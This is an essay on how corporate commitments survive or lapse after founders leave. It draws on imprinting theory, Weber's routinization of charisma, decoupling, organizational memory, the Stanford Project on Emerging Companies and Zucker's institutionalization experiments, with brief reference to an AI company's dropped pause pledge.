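# Why some corporate commitments outlive their founders: imprinting, identity, memory and the case of AI safety pledges

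## What would it mean for a company's commitment to outlive its founder?

A corporate commitment is a firm's undertaking to do or not do something, even when breaking it would be profitable. The firm may state the commitment in public or just practise it. Some commitments bar the firm from building, selling or releasing a certain product, or allow it to do so only under set conditions. Others govern how people work, such as a rule that nobody opens a pipe before isolating it from the supply.

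Many of these commitments begin with a founder. While the founders hold the top posts or a controlling vote, it is hard to tell what the firm has committed to from what the founders happen to want. Once they leave, the two can be told apart. The chemical company DuPont traced its safety rules to the gunpowder mills its founder opened in 1802. Anthropic, an AI company, dropped a pledge to pause development while its founders still ran the company.

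The most important words in the definition are "even when breaking it would pay". They follow a distinction that the economist Amartya Sen drew in 1977 and that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains. If news of torture makes someone feel sick and they act to stop it, they act from sympathy, because acting relieves their own distress. If the news leaves them no worse off but they think torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, Sen calls that commitment. He was writing about individuals, but the distinction can apply to firms if profit takes the place of feelings. A toymaker may test its paint because parents pay extra for tested toys, but it is committed to testing only if it would continue after they stopped paying extra.

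### The forms a commitment can take

The loosest form of commitment is a leader's word, such as a statement to staff, an interview or a known refusal. It binds as long as the leader means it and others defer to the leader. A published policy is firmer, because someone has to revise or withdraw a document to end it, and outsiders can compare the versions. A routine is a pattern of action that several people repeat together, such as a test before every shipment. People can follow a routine for years without holding any view about it. A shared value is a view that staff do hold, and they object when someone proposes to break it, whether or not a document covers the case. A legal duty, such as a clause in a charter, a contract or a condition of a licence, differs from all of these because someone outside management may be able to enforce it.

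A single commitment often takes several of these forms at once, and one can end while others continue. A firm may also leave a good practice out of its written policies so that outsiders expect less and managers can drop it later. A search of published policies will therefore miss some commitments and overstate others.

### Four ways a commitment ends

The most obvious way for a commitment to end is for the founder to retire, die or lose control and the successor to drop it. Even then, the cause can be hard to identify. Boards often replace leaders when business is bad, which also makes commitments harder to afford, so the founder might have dropped the same commitment a year later if they had stayed.

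Founders also drop their own commitments, as the Anthropic case shows. They may be able to do so more easily than a successor, because staff who trust a founder tend to accept the founder's latest view as the correct interpretation of the old promise.

Firms do not always announce that they have abandoned a commitment. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with 2020 targets for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. The target was met by 633 firms and missed by 88. The remaining 320 had stopped mentioning the target in their reporting and had disclosed no outcome by 2021. Some of them had replaced it with a more ambitious target with a later date, so dropping a target does not always mean giving up on cutting emissions. But among the firms that dropped an absolute target and whose own emissions figures allowed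 a check, 63.2% would have missed it. The media covered three of the 88 disclosed failures, and all three firms had already admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. The study groups firms by industry and country, not by who led them, so it cannot show how many dropped their targets when an executive left.

In the third kind of ending, a firm keeps its formal policy while daily work departs from it, which sociologists call decoupling. The classic account, Meyer and Rowan's (1977) *Institutionalized Organizations*, tries to explain why organizations have so many offices, programmes and procedures with so little bearing on what their people do. It argues that society comes to regard certain structures as proper, and that organizations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting them, whether or not the work improves. But the structures also cost money and fit particular situations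 badly. Managers would lose efficiency by following them to the letter and legitimacy by abandoning them, so they keep the structures and let the work vary. They protect this arrangement by leaving goals vague, delegating to professionals and keeping inspection light. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

This can all happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan held that people inside such organizations act in real good faith, and that staff who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, later found support for this in 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical outside pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination,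 the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged unplanned.

Decoupling makes it especially hard to judge whether a commitment has survived. If Meyer and Rowan are right that managers and outsiders both avoid close inspection, records should be thinnest where the gap between policy and practice is widest. Their article offers theoretical propositions, though, and concerns structures that organizations copy from their surroundings. A founder's odd private rule does not begin as a copy, and may become ceremonial only once customers or regulators start giving the firm credit for it. Conditions have also changed since the article appeared in 1977. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes growing pressure on organizations to align their policies and practices as demands for accountability and transparency spread.

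Finally, a commitment can lapse because nobody remembers what it was for. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and for fourteen years a safety adviser at the British company ICI, collected cases of this. The clearest case in *Lessons from Disaster* (Kletz, 1993) begins in 1928, when gas leaked past a closed valve into a pipe that workmen believed was empty. One of them struck a match to see what he was doing, and the explosion killed a man. The accident report warned staff never to rely on a valve alone and recommended a slip-plate, a solid plate that blocks the pipe. A year later the company put the advice into a handbook for every employee.

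Over the following decades staff stopped using slip-plates for most repairs. In 1967, at a newer site 10 km away, a fitter opened a pump whose valve someone had left open. Hot oil came out and caught fire, killing three men. The company then required slip-plates and locked valves. People at the new site remembered the fire, but people at the old site forgot it. In 1987 hydrogen leaked past closed valves at the old site and exploded, injuring a welder, and the accident report recommended slip-plates.

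Kletz admitted that he did not know why the practice had lapsed the first time; perhaps the plates were awkward to fit. He generally attributes such lapses to staff turnover. After about ten years, most of the staff on a plant have changed, and someone keen to cut costs asks why the crew follows such a slow procedure. When nobody can answer, someone abolishes the procedure without thinking of it as a promise.

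### Why survival counts only once the commitment is costly

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, make electronic door locks, and both founders pledge never to sell the records of who came in and when. Twenty years later, both founders have gone and neither firm has sold a record. Nobody ever offered to buy Alder's records. Birch turned down an offer worth a third of its yearly profit two years after its founder retired. The two firms would look identical in a table of broken and unbroken pledges, but only Birch's history is evidence that something in the firm kept it to its pledge. Had Birch refused three such offers and accepted a fourth, it would rank below Alder in the table, which seems wrong.

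Political scientists faced the same difficulty with treaties. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states mostly comply with their agreements and that punishment does little to explain why. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little of them. They compared those scholars to a school board member who counts the mistakes at thirty concerts, half of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She finds few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without checking whether the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

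She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues proposed "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more states are tempted to cheat. In their worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, agree to cut them, and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again for a time. A cut of 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, until even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

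The measure is somewhat hard to apply to firms because we can only guess what a company would have done without its pledge. The best available estimate is usually what it was doing just before. Depth also changes over time. A promise not to sell something costs a company no revenue until there is a buyer, but may cost it a great deal once a competitor starts selling it.

The evidence from emissions targets is mixed. The energy sector had the highest share of disappeared targets, around 39%, and materials had the highest share of open failures, around 14%. Health care and finance, where cutting emissions is presumably easier, did well. This pattern fits the idea that companies drop or miss commitments that are expensive to keep, but Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the firm failed to meet it.

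They also found that missing a target brought no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or shareholder proposals, and almost none in environmental ratings, although the original announcement had improved both media sentiment and ratings. The partial exceptions are Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose failures made headlines and whose shares then did about 6 and 4 percent worse than expected, but two firms are too few to support a general conclusion. Most of the others benefited from announcing a target and weren't punished for missing it, so if a firm like that keeps an expensive promise, something other than fear of outsiders is probably responsible.

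One weakness of this test is that a company known for refusing offers may get few of them. Its record would then show few refusals because of the commitment, not because keeping it required little sacrifice. Alder might be such a company. Checking this would require knowing whether buyers were approaching its competitors.

### Six explanations and what they predict

Researchers have proposed several things that might carry a commitment past the people who made it.

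The first possible explanation for a lasting commitment is that it dates from the firm's founding. *Historicizing Imprinting* traces this idea to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued that distinctive features that emerge when a firm begins sometimes endure through growth, changes of management and entry into new markets. Such a feature is called an imprint, and the time when a firm is unusually open to taking one on is called a sensitive period.

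Max Weber used "charisma" for the authority of a person whom followers regard as exceptional. Swatos, in *Routinization*, summarizes Weber's view that such authority "cannot directly survive the loss of the leader". It lasts only if the followers turn it into offices, laws or traditions, a process called the routinization of charisma.

A third explanation is organizational identity, which Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined in 1985. *Conducting Research on Organizational Identity* (2006) summarizes it as what members perceive as central, distinctive and enduring about their organization. A commitment that is part of this identity is hard to break because members would then see the firm as a different firm.

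On the memory account, a commitment lasts as long as people in the firm still know the reason for it or can find it in records they consult. Kletz was pessimistic about this: "Organisations have no memory; only people have memories and they move on."

The staffing account explains a commitment's survival by who works at the company. Applicants choose firms that suit them, firms hire applicants who fit, and employees who do not fit leave, so the staff grow more alike and continue to want what the founder wanted.

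Economists expect a promise to hold as long as keeping it benefits the company more than breaking it, counting reputation, penalties and future business. A plan that was best when a leader announced it may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out, a problem they call time inconsistency.

| What carries the commitment | What should happen when the founder leaves | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
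| Founding conditions | Little; the imprint does not need the founder's presence | A new sensitive period, such as a merger or a crisis |
| Rules and offices | It survives if offices and rules already hold the founder's authority, and otherwise fails quickly | A successor who changes the rule by the proper procedure |
| Identity | It survives, and a successor who attacks it meets resistance from staff | A change in what members think the firm is |
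| Memory | Nothing at first, then decay as those who know the reasons leave | Turnover and unread records, over a decade or so |
| Staff | Nothing at first, then drift in whatever direction hiring takes | Rapid growth, or the departure of those who cared most |
| Incentives | Nothing, unless the departure changes what breaking it would cost or gain | A rise in the price of keeping it, whoever is in charge |

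The predictions overlap, and a real firm may have several of these supports at once. A commitment that survives the first year after a founder leaves fits almost every row of the table. The timing of a failure distinguishes the rows better. A collapse within months of the departure suggests that the founder's authority never passed into rules, whereas a gradual decline over ten years more likely reflects forgetting or a change of staff. If the commitment breaks in the same quarter that a competitor makes it expensive to keep, the founder's departure may have had little to do with it.

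## How do the conditions of a firm's founding leave a lasting mark?

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), Arthur Stinchcombe observed that American industries still reflected the period in which they had formed. Farming and shopkeeping, which predate the factory, still relied heavily on unpaid family members in the mid-twentieth century. Industries that arose in the railway age or later had salaried managers and large clerical staffs. He reasoned that founders build with the technology, labour, law and business ideas of their day, and that many organizations keep the resulting structure after conditions change.

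Later researchers named this imprinting, after the way a newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first moving thing it sees. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016), in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, describe how scholars came to use the word for almost any influence of the past on the present. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik narrowed the term in 2013. Under their definition, a firm is imprinted only if it takes on features of its surroundings during a brief sensitive period and keeps them even after those surroundings change considerably.

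The requirement that the surroundings change rules out many cases. If a firm tests every product because the law requires it, its testing is not an imprint. If the legislature repealed that law thirty years ago and the firm still tests every product, imprinting could explain why.

A founder can be the source of an imprint as well as pass one on. In a 2015 review of 119 studies, Zeki Simsek, Brian Fox and Ciaran Heavey counted individuals and existing organizations as sources alongside the wider environment. The sociologist Victoria Johnson showed in a 2007 study of the Paris Opera's beginnings that founders choose and combine elements from what is around them, and that powerful outsiders help or obstruct them. So a restraint that dates from a firm's first year may reflect what its first backers would accept as much as what its founder believed.

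Imprinting differs from path dependence and from cohort effects. Suppose Alder, the imaginary lock maker that never sold its entry records, opened in a year when a scandal over stolen records filled the newspapers. If the founder made the pledge in response, and the firm kept it long after the public lost interest, the pledge would be an imprint. Under path dependence, the start could be trivial. The founder happens to turn down one buyer for the records, a few hospitals hear about it and place orders, Alder designs its next lock for hospitals, and ten years later it would lose most of its customers if it sold records. Each step made the next more likely, and conditions at the founding explain very little.

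A cohort effect is any lasting similarity among firms founded at the same time. Imprinting can produce one, but so can crowding. If too many lock makers opened in the same year, they might all stay small for decades just because they had to share customers.

### Why an imprint lasts

An old arrangement may last because it still works better than the alternatives. Stinchcombe also gave reasons why one might last even when it no longer works better.

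Founding conditions last partly because of inertia. Changing a central feature of a firm costs money, interrupts work and disrupts habits that people rely on. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) uses an older example, the university. A university changes its textbooks constantly but would find it extraordinarily difficult to move from the liberal arts to vocational training, because the curriculum determines who works there and who gets the money.

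Inertia presumably protects a restraint more when the firm would have to build more to break it. A company that has never made weapons has no weapons plant, no sales staff who know defence ministries and no licences, so inertia does a good deal to sustain its refusal. But Birch, the other imaginary lock maker, already holds the entry records in a database, so it could break its pledge by signing a contract.

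Institutionalization is the process by which people come to take a practice for granted or value it for itself. People's careers also come to depend on it. The head of a testing department, for example, owes their rank, budget and staff to testing, and will usually defend it without any instruction from the founder. Warren Boeker's 1989 study of firms' first strategies, which Favero and colleagues summarize, fits this account. How long a strategy lasted depended partly on whether the department that served it had gained influence early. It also depended on how much of the company the founding managers still owned, so an apparent imprint may just reflect the continuing control of founders with large stakes.

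Finally, a firm can keep an inefficient habit if no competitor punishes it. This part of the theory is the least encouraging for costly commitments, because a restraint often becomes costly when competitors start doing what it forbids. Competition is then no longer weak, and only inertia and institutionalization can preserve the imprint. Research by Lloyd Harris and Emmanuel Ogbonna in 1999 points in the same direction, since the founders' visions that lasted and were associated with good results were flexible and suited the firm's environment.

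### How an imprint fades, strengthens or finds a new use

Simsek, Fox and Heavey treated imprints as changeable. An imprint can decay after a change of management or a run of poor results, or when managers look far outside the firm for new ideas. It can also grow stronger, because a company that has invested money and pride in a practice tends to invest more, and staff get better at what they repeat. A later imprint may also combine with the original to produce something that neither the founder nor the newcomers would have designed.

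Imprints can also acquire new uses. Marquis and Zhi Huang studied this in a 2010 paper on American commercial banks. Some states had long allowed banks to open branches, while others limited them to one or a few offices. Banks founded in states with branching had to learn to manage scattered offices. Decades later, when states opened their borders to banks from elsewhere, that experience helped these banks buy and absorb others, and they made more acquisitions. Marquis and Huang called this exaptation, a term from evolutionary biology for a trait that arose for one purpose and now serves another. The usual example is feathers, which may have kept animals warm before any of them flew.

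For commitments, exaptation means a practice can outlast the purpose behind it. A founder might insist on slow, expensive testing out of concern for customers, and a successor might keep it because small competitors cannot afford to match it. If testing became cheap, the successor's reason would disappear, but the founder's would still apply.

Favero and colleagues add that people inside the firm contest its founding imprint, so on their view it lasts because somebody keeps defending it. Founders try to spread their view of the business and resist other people's, while colleagues promote alternatives. Both sides retell the firm's origins to support their case.

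### What the Stanford researchers measured

Much of this theory rests on single case histories or on firms that researchers studied only long after the founding. James Baron and Michael Hannan started the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies in 1994 to study firms while they were young. The researchers chose Silicon Valley technology companies that had at least ten employees and were no more than about ten years old, with a typical age of six.

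In each company they interviewed a founder and the current chief executive. They asked the founder whether there had been a model or blueprint in mind at the start for how to organize the firm, and they asked the chief executive the same question about the present. The answers differed along three dimensions:

- Attachment, or what keeps employees at the firm: a sense of belonging, interesting work, or money.
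- Selection, or what the firm hires for: skills for the task at hand, long-term potential, or fit with colleagues.
- Coordination, or what keeps work on track: peers and shared culture, professional standards, formal procedures, or the boss's direct oversight.

These options allow 36 combinations, but five kept recurring. The table lists these five blueprints with the counts Hannan and colleagues reported for 156 firms. Their "commitment" blueprint refers to employees' emotional attachment to the firm, not to a pledge the firm has made.

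| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Coordination | Founders who held it | Firms whose chief executive later held the same one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
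| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 | 48 |

In 94 of the 156 firms, or 60 percent, the founder and the chief executive fell in the same row. This slightly overstates persistence, because half of those firms were in the bottom row, where a company can swap one unusual combination for another without leaving the row. Among the 86 firms that began with one of the five blueprints, 46 still had it. By a stricter measure, which counts a difference on any dimension, 49 percent of all the firms had changed. These companies were young and many still had a founder in charge, yet about half lost their original imprint within about a decade, so imprinting is at best a tendency.

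The better evidence for imprinting is that a founder's original blueprint was strongly related to how many managers and administrators the firm employed years later, while the current chief executive's blueprint was not. If founders had been adjusting their memories to fit the current company, the chief executive's description of it should have matched its staffing better than the founder's original blueprint did.

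### What changing the blueprint cost

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, looked at whether employees leave when a firm abandons its founder's blueprint. They had yearly staff turnover figures from 101 companies, with an average of about 13 percent, and could compare blueprints in 93 of them. Their simplest equation predicts the square root of annual turnover:

√(turnover) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

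Predicted turnover is about 7 percent a year (2.594 squared) for a firm that changed none of the three dimensions and about 21 percent (4.574 squared) for a firm that changed all three. The article gives the gap as 3.92 points, but that figure is the square of the added term alone. At those turnover rates, the unchanged firm would have about 75 percent of its original staff after four years, and the changed firm about 39 percent. The effect stayed almost as large after the researchers allowed for a firm's age, size, venture capital funding and changes of chief executive.

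Most of the employees who left seem to have been long-serving. For each dimension changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share hired in the past six months was about 5 points higher. Baron and colleagues had no direct record of who left, so they inferred this from how long the remaining staff had been there.

Turnover rose when companies moved towards bureaucracy or autocracy but fell when they left bureaucracy for the engineering blueprint, so employees apparently welcomed some changes. However, several of these comparisons depend on one or two companies. The researchers also could not date the changes of blueprint, so high turnover may sometimes have prompted the change. They called their findings "suggestive, not definitive".

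The later study partly addressed that problem by counting only what happened after the interviews. Hannan and colleagues followed 154 of the firms until June 2001. By then 28 had failed, meaning they had closed, disappeared without trace or been sold in circumstances that commentators described as a failure. Firms whose blueprint had changed before the interviews were about three times as likely to fail in any given month as those whose blueprint had not.

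None of the roughly eleven firms with a commitment blueprint at founding failed, but this could be due to chance. With an overall failure rate of 18 percent, eleven firms picked at random would all survive about one time in nine.

The main doubt about the tripled risk is that financial trouble could cause both the change and the failure. Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that firms often change how they manage employees in order to cut costs. Interviews with founders and chief executives also suggested that investors sometimes pushed for tighter controls during a financial crunch. The statistical analysis controlled for revenue, but it counted revenue as zero in the monthly records that had no revenue report, which were about a third of the total. Hannan and colleagues looked for other predictors of blueprint changes and found none that were significant beyond industry,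 revenue and age, which the analysis already included. That weakens the doubt, but it does not rule out a cash shortage that only the board knew about.

### When someone else took over from the founder

Of the firms where a founder was still chief executive, 64.3 percent had kept the founding blueprint on all three dimensions, compared with only 23.6 percent of those where a non-founder had taken over. If an imprint does not depend on the founder's presence, this gap should have been small.

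Part of the gap may come from the method. In a founder-led firm, the same person could have described both the original blueprint and the current one, and people tend to present themselves as consistent. A new chief executive could have described the blueprint differently from the founder even if the company's daily practice had hardly changed. Boards also tend to bring in a new chief executive when they want change, so the founder's departure and the change in blueprint may share a cause. Even so, these figures don't support the idea that a founder's design usually survives a successor unchanged.

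The departure itself did little damage. A change of chief executive went with higher turnover, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for changes of blueprint, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. The results for failure look similar. Sixty of the 156 firms had hired a chief executive from outside, and 42 of those had also changed blueprint. Those 42 had about the same risk of failure as firms that had changed blueprint without hiring an outsider. The other 18, which had kept their blueprint, failed no more often than firms that had done neither, although with so few companies the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

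Employees may therefore care less about who leads the firm than about whether a new leader keeps the terms on which they joined. In this account, succession matters mostly because those terms are likely to change when it happens.

Founders who change the terms may even provoke more resentment than successors who do. Staff turnover after a change of blueprint was highest in companies that still had their first chief executive, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that changed blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive saw their market value grow about 5 percent a month more slowly than firms that made neither change. The gap was 3 percent for firms that made both. Hannan and colleagues suggest that staff expect a newcomer to change things but see a reversal by the people who hired them as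 a worse breach of trust. If that is right, a founder's standing with staff helps less in dropping a promise than it might seem to. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few dozen companies during the dot-com boom and crash.

### Objections to the theory, and the replies

Researchers often label a trait an imprint only after it has lasted, and when the theory is used this way, no evidence can count against it. Alder's pledge would be called an imprint if it lasted forty years, but would go unstudied if Alder dropped it after five. In 2014, the management scholars Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken made a related complaint, which Favero and colleagues repeat, that many studies look back from the present to "a kind of stylized past" and skip the years in between.

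Defenders can answer with studies that measure the founding condition independently of the outcome. Marquis and Huang could look up which states allowed branching when a bank opened, whatever the bank did later. The Stanford researchers recorded every founder's blueprint, including blueprints that had since disappeared. But they had to ask founders to recall ideas up to ten years old, so their study only partly answers the objection.

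Survivorship is harder to deal with. The Stanford sample included only companies that had reached ten employees and had not already failed. Suppose 50 of 100 young firms change blueprint, and 30 percent of those fail, compared with 10 percent of the rest. That leaves 35 changed firms and 45 unchanged ones. A researcher who studied only the survivors would find that 56 percent kept their founder's blueprint, when only half of the original firms did, so some of the apparent persistence comes from the absence of firms that changed and then failed.

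The bias can also run the other way when keeping a promise costs a company money. A company that turns down profitable work may go bankrupt or have to sell itself to a competitor, and a promise it kept to the end then drops out of the sample. A list of old firms with old principles could therefore overstate or understate how well such principles last, and we couldn't tell which from the list alone.

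Marquis and Tilcsik can account for imprints that vanish because they treat founding as only one sensitive period. A firm can pass through others, in which new conditions overwrite the old imprint or mix with it. This is plausible, and it explains why founding traits might hold for decades and then give way quickly after a merger or a crisis. But it also makes the theory harder to disprove, because any lasting trait can be called an imprint and any change can be attributed to a new sensitive period. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify in advance which events count as sensitive periods and check whether founding traits change more often during those events than between them.

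The last difficulty is that most of this research concerns strategy, structure or employment, and very little concerns restraint. Employment is probably a favourable case for imprinting because employees are a party to the arrangement. In Silicon Valley in the 1990s they could leave and find another job almost at once, so a firm that changed the terms quickly lost staff. An engineer who joined for the freedom to choose projects, and now has to fill in forms for a supervisor, has a personal reason to leave. But the same engineer may lose nothing, and could even get a larger bonus, when the company starts selling something its founder refused to sell.

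## How does a founder's personal authority become rules and offices?

A firm can keep its founder's staffing pattern without anyone intending to, but someone has to repeat a refusal each time a buyer or an ambitious manager asks. The founder can do this while in charge. Afterwards, other people have to be able to say no and have their colleagues accept the answer.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of how authority passes from a person to an organization. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he distinguished three grounds on which people accept orders as rightful. Under legal authority, they obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only within the limits those rules set for the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief whose position rests on long custom. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader they believe to be exceptional.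 Weber declined to judge whether such a leader really was exceptional, since only the followers' belief mattered for his purpose. He expected most real organizations to mix the three.

A company formally runs on legal authority, but the founder of a successful company often has charismatic authority as well. Staff accept decisions from such a founder that they would question from a hired manager.

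Charismatic authority is a poor basis for a promise, even before the founder leaves. It depends on success, and Weber thought it would probably disappear if the leader failed for long. He noted that Chinese emperors had to do public penance after droughts and floods, which people took as signs that the ruler had lost heaven's favour. Existing rules don't bind a charismatic leader either, an attitude Weber summed up with the biblical formula "It is written …, but I say unto you …". This helps explain why staff may let a founder revise an old pledge. An entry on charisma in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society attributes the instability to a lack of both "institutional restraints and institutional supports".

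### Finding a successor

The need for routinization usually becomes obvious when the leader goes, because followers then need a reason to obey the next person. Weber listed six ways to give them one. He took his examples mainly from religions and states, so the company equivalents below are only rough.

| How the group gets a successor | Weber's example | Why people accept the successor | Nearest equivalent in a company |
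|---|---|---|---|
| Followers search for someone with known signs | The Dalai Lama | The person fits the criteria | A board recruits against a written profile |
| An oracle, lots or another sign decides | King Saul | People trust the method | None in ordinary use |
| The leader names someone | Roman dictators | The leader made the choice | The founder picks the next chief executive |
| The leader's staff name someone and the community agrees | Bishops and popes | The right people chose correctly | Senior partners choose one of themselves |
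| A relative inherits | Hereditary monarchs | Descent | A family firm |
| A ritual passes on the gift | Priests and anointed kings | The person holds the office | A post whose powers belong to whoever holds it |

A successor named by the founder draws authority from the founder's standing. That authority helps the successor uphold an unpopular refusal, but it helps just as much in dropping one, because staff may assume the founder would have approved.

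In Weber's account, a leader's staff originally had a duty, when choosing a successor, to identify the person who truly had charisma. Their choice was not an election, because a minority could be right and the majority wrong. Over time, people came to judge the choice by whether the electors had followed the correct formalities, such as a coronation. If a company changed in a similar way, a new chief executive's position would be secure whatever their view of the founder's commitments, unless the procedure required the directors to consider those commitments.

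Inheritance separates authority from personal qualities even further. Weber noted that a hereditary ruler might have no personal charisma at all. Someone who inherits a controlling stake gets the founder's votes but may not share the founder's scruples. Anthropic's founders still run the company and own a share of it, and have not yet handed over to successors.

Weber called the result of the sixth method the charisma of office. A priest's powers come from ordination and do not depend on the priest's character, and Swatos adds that the office lends its sanctity to whatever the holder does in it. This helps enforce a safety rule, because a head of testing whose post carries the power to stop a shipment does not need to be brave or admired to use it. But a careless head of testing has the same power to let the shipment go. Christians fought for centuries, from the Donatists of late antiquity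 to the Puritans, over whether an unworthy priest kept a priest's powers.

A founder can also write detailed legal rules to try to avoid relying on any successor's character, as Ernst Abbe did in his statutes for the optical firm Zeiss.

### Followers who need a living

Weber thought the staff posed a more fundamental problem than succession, which gets most of the attention. A charismatic leader's first followers have no salaries, ranks or careers. They live on gifts, or on booty if the leader is a warlord. Only a few enthusiasts will live like this permanently. The rest want a family, a dependable income and a recognized position, and the movement will break up if they cannot have these.

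These followers therefore have their own reasons to make the leader's authority impersonal. Heller explains in *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History* that their plans are at risk as long as everything depends on one living person. The followers create posts, attach incomes to them, and set training or tests that newcomers must pass. Weber observed that a genuinely charismatic leader can reject such entry requirements, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot.

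Something similar happens in a growing company. The first ten employees may accept low pay and vague jobs because they believe in the founder, though their shares also give them a financial motive. By the time the company hires its five-hundredth employee, new hires want a job description.

Officeholders defend their offices, as the head of a testing department does, but their duties may not include keeping the founder's promise. Suppose the lock maker Birch appoints a privacy officer. If the officer's only duty is to refuse sales of entry records, the officer protects the job by keeping the pledge. If the duty is to "oversee data partnerships", the officer can approve a sale, keep the job and probably gain staff.

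Weber also expected conflict between people who claimed the leader's personal gift and people who held offices. In the early church, bishops and priests gradually took over the power to absolve mortal sins from martyrs and ascetics. Companies may see a milder version when an early employee insists on what the founder meant and the general counsel points out who now has authority to interpret the policy.

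### How staff come to value a rule for itself

People can fill an office for decades without caring why it exists. They come to care through what the American sociologist Philip Selznick called institutionalizing, which he defined in *Leadership in Administration* (1957) as to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Staff give up a purely technical procedure when a cheaper one appears. Once they value the procedure for itself, they resist replacing it and feel that the organization would lose something.

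Selznick made this the central task of leadership. Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT, was more specific about how founders do it. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) separated what leaders do from the statements and structures that back it up. Staff learn a founder's values mainly from:

- what the founder pays attention to, measures and gets upset about;
- how the founder reacts to a crisis;
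- where the money goes;
- what the founder does personally and teaches others to do;
- who gets rewards and status;
- whom the founder hires, promotes and dismisses.

Schein classed slogans, charters and formal statements of philosophy as weaker ways to instill values, along with organizational structure, procedures, rituals, buildings and stories about the past. These reinforce a value only when they agree with the founder's conduct. If a founder signs a safety charter and then promotes a manager who shipped an untested product on time, staff will learn that deadlines come first.

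Crises matter so much because people are anxious and watch the leader closely. A crisis is also likely to be the first time that keeping the promise costs serious money. Schein added that the weaker group, which includes structures and procedures, becomes more important as a company ages. Structures and procedures that only supported the founder begin to constrain later leaders, and may influence whom the company considers suitable to lead it. A charter can therefore become powerful, but mostly after years of consistent conduct have given people a reason to believe it.

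Schein based much of this on his consulting work, where he could watch founders closely but had no comparison group. His list is plausible and useful for examining a firm, but it does not show how much each item contributes.

### An experiment with a light in a dark room

Researchers have tested part of the argument on strangers in the laboratory. If people look at a fixed point of light in a dark room, it seems to move, because they can see nothing else to judge its position by. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who described the effect in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, used it in the 1930s to study social influence. *Autokinetic Effect* summarizes his main results. People judging alone settled on their own ranges, which varied from one to ten inches. In groups their estimates converged, and they kept using the group's standard when they later judged alone.

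In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether such a standard could survive after everyone who held it had been replaced. They planted actors who said the light moved about 15 inches, when people judging alone typically said about 4. They then replaced the members one at a time. The inflated estimates outlasted the final actor by four or five replacements, but each new group drifted back towards the estimates people gave alone.

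Lynne Zucker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the decay might depend on whom participants believed they were learning from. In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), she used the same light but varied the instructions. In the personal-influence condition, the participant sat with another person. In the organizational condition, participants heard that they were taking part in a model of a large organization whose members come and go. The office condition was the same, except that the senior member had the title "Light Operator".

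She ran three experiments under these conditions. To study transmission, she paired a participant with an actor who gave high estimates. The actor then left, the participant became the experienced member, and a newcomer took the empty seat, so the estimate could pass to people who had never met the actor. To study maintenance, she had participants judge the light again later. To study resistance to change, she brought in a new person who tried to change their estimates.

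Estimates from a Light Operator changed least as they passed down the chain, lasted best and were the hardest to dislodge. Estimates from another member of an organization came second on all three measures, and those from an individual came last. The title of Light Operator carried no power to reward or punish. Participants apparently took an officeholder's answer as a fact about the light and an individual's answer as that person's opinion.

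This is the best direct evidence that a practice can last longer when it is tied to an office rather than a person. But it has limits as a guide to corporate promises. Participants had no reason to prefer one number to another, so they gave up nothing by repeating a Light Operator's estimate. A simpler explanation is that they may have assumed someone with a title knew more about the light. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, listed this difference in information among the competing interpretations of such results.

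She also argued in her review that sanctions tend to undermine institutionalization, because people infer from a threat that attractive alternatives exist. Someone who has never thought of selling customer records does not need a penalty clause. Once a competitor starts making money from them, everyone at the company can see the alternative, and their unthinking support for the restraint is likely to weaken. Penalties may then be necessary, even if they confirm that people could now gain by breaking the rule.

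A change in vocabulary can be an early sign that a practice is becoming accepted. Zucker described how American companies' payments to fend off hostile takeovers were first called "blackmail", which is a crime, and later "greenmail". Civil service rules also became more secure as the original reason for them faded. Zucker found that reformers first promoted the rules as a cure for corrupt party bosses, and that city governments later adopted them as a normal part of modern administration.

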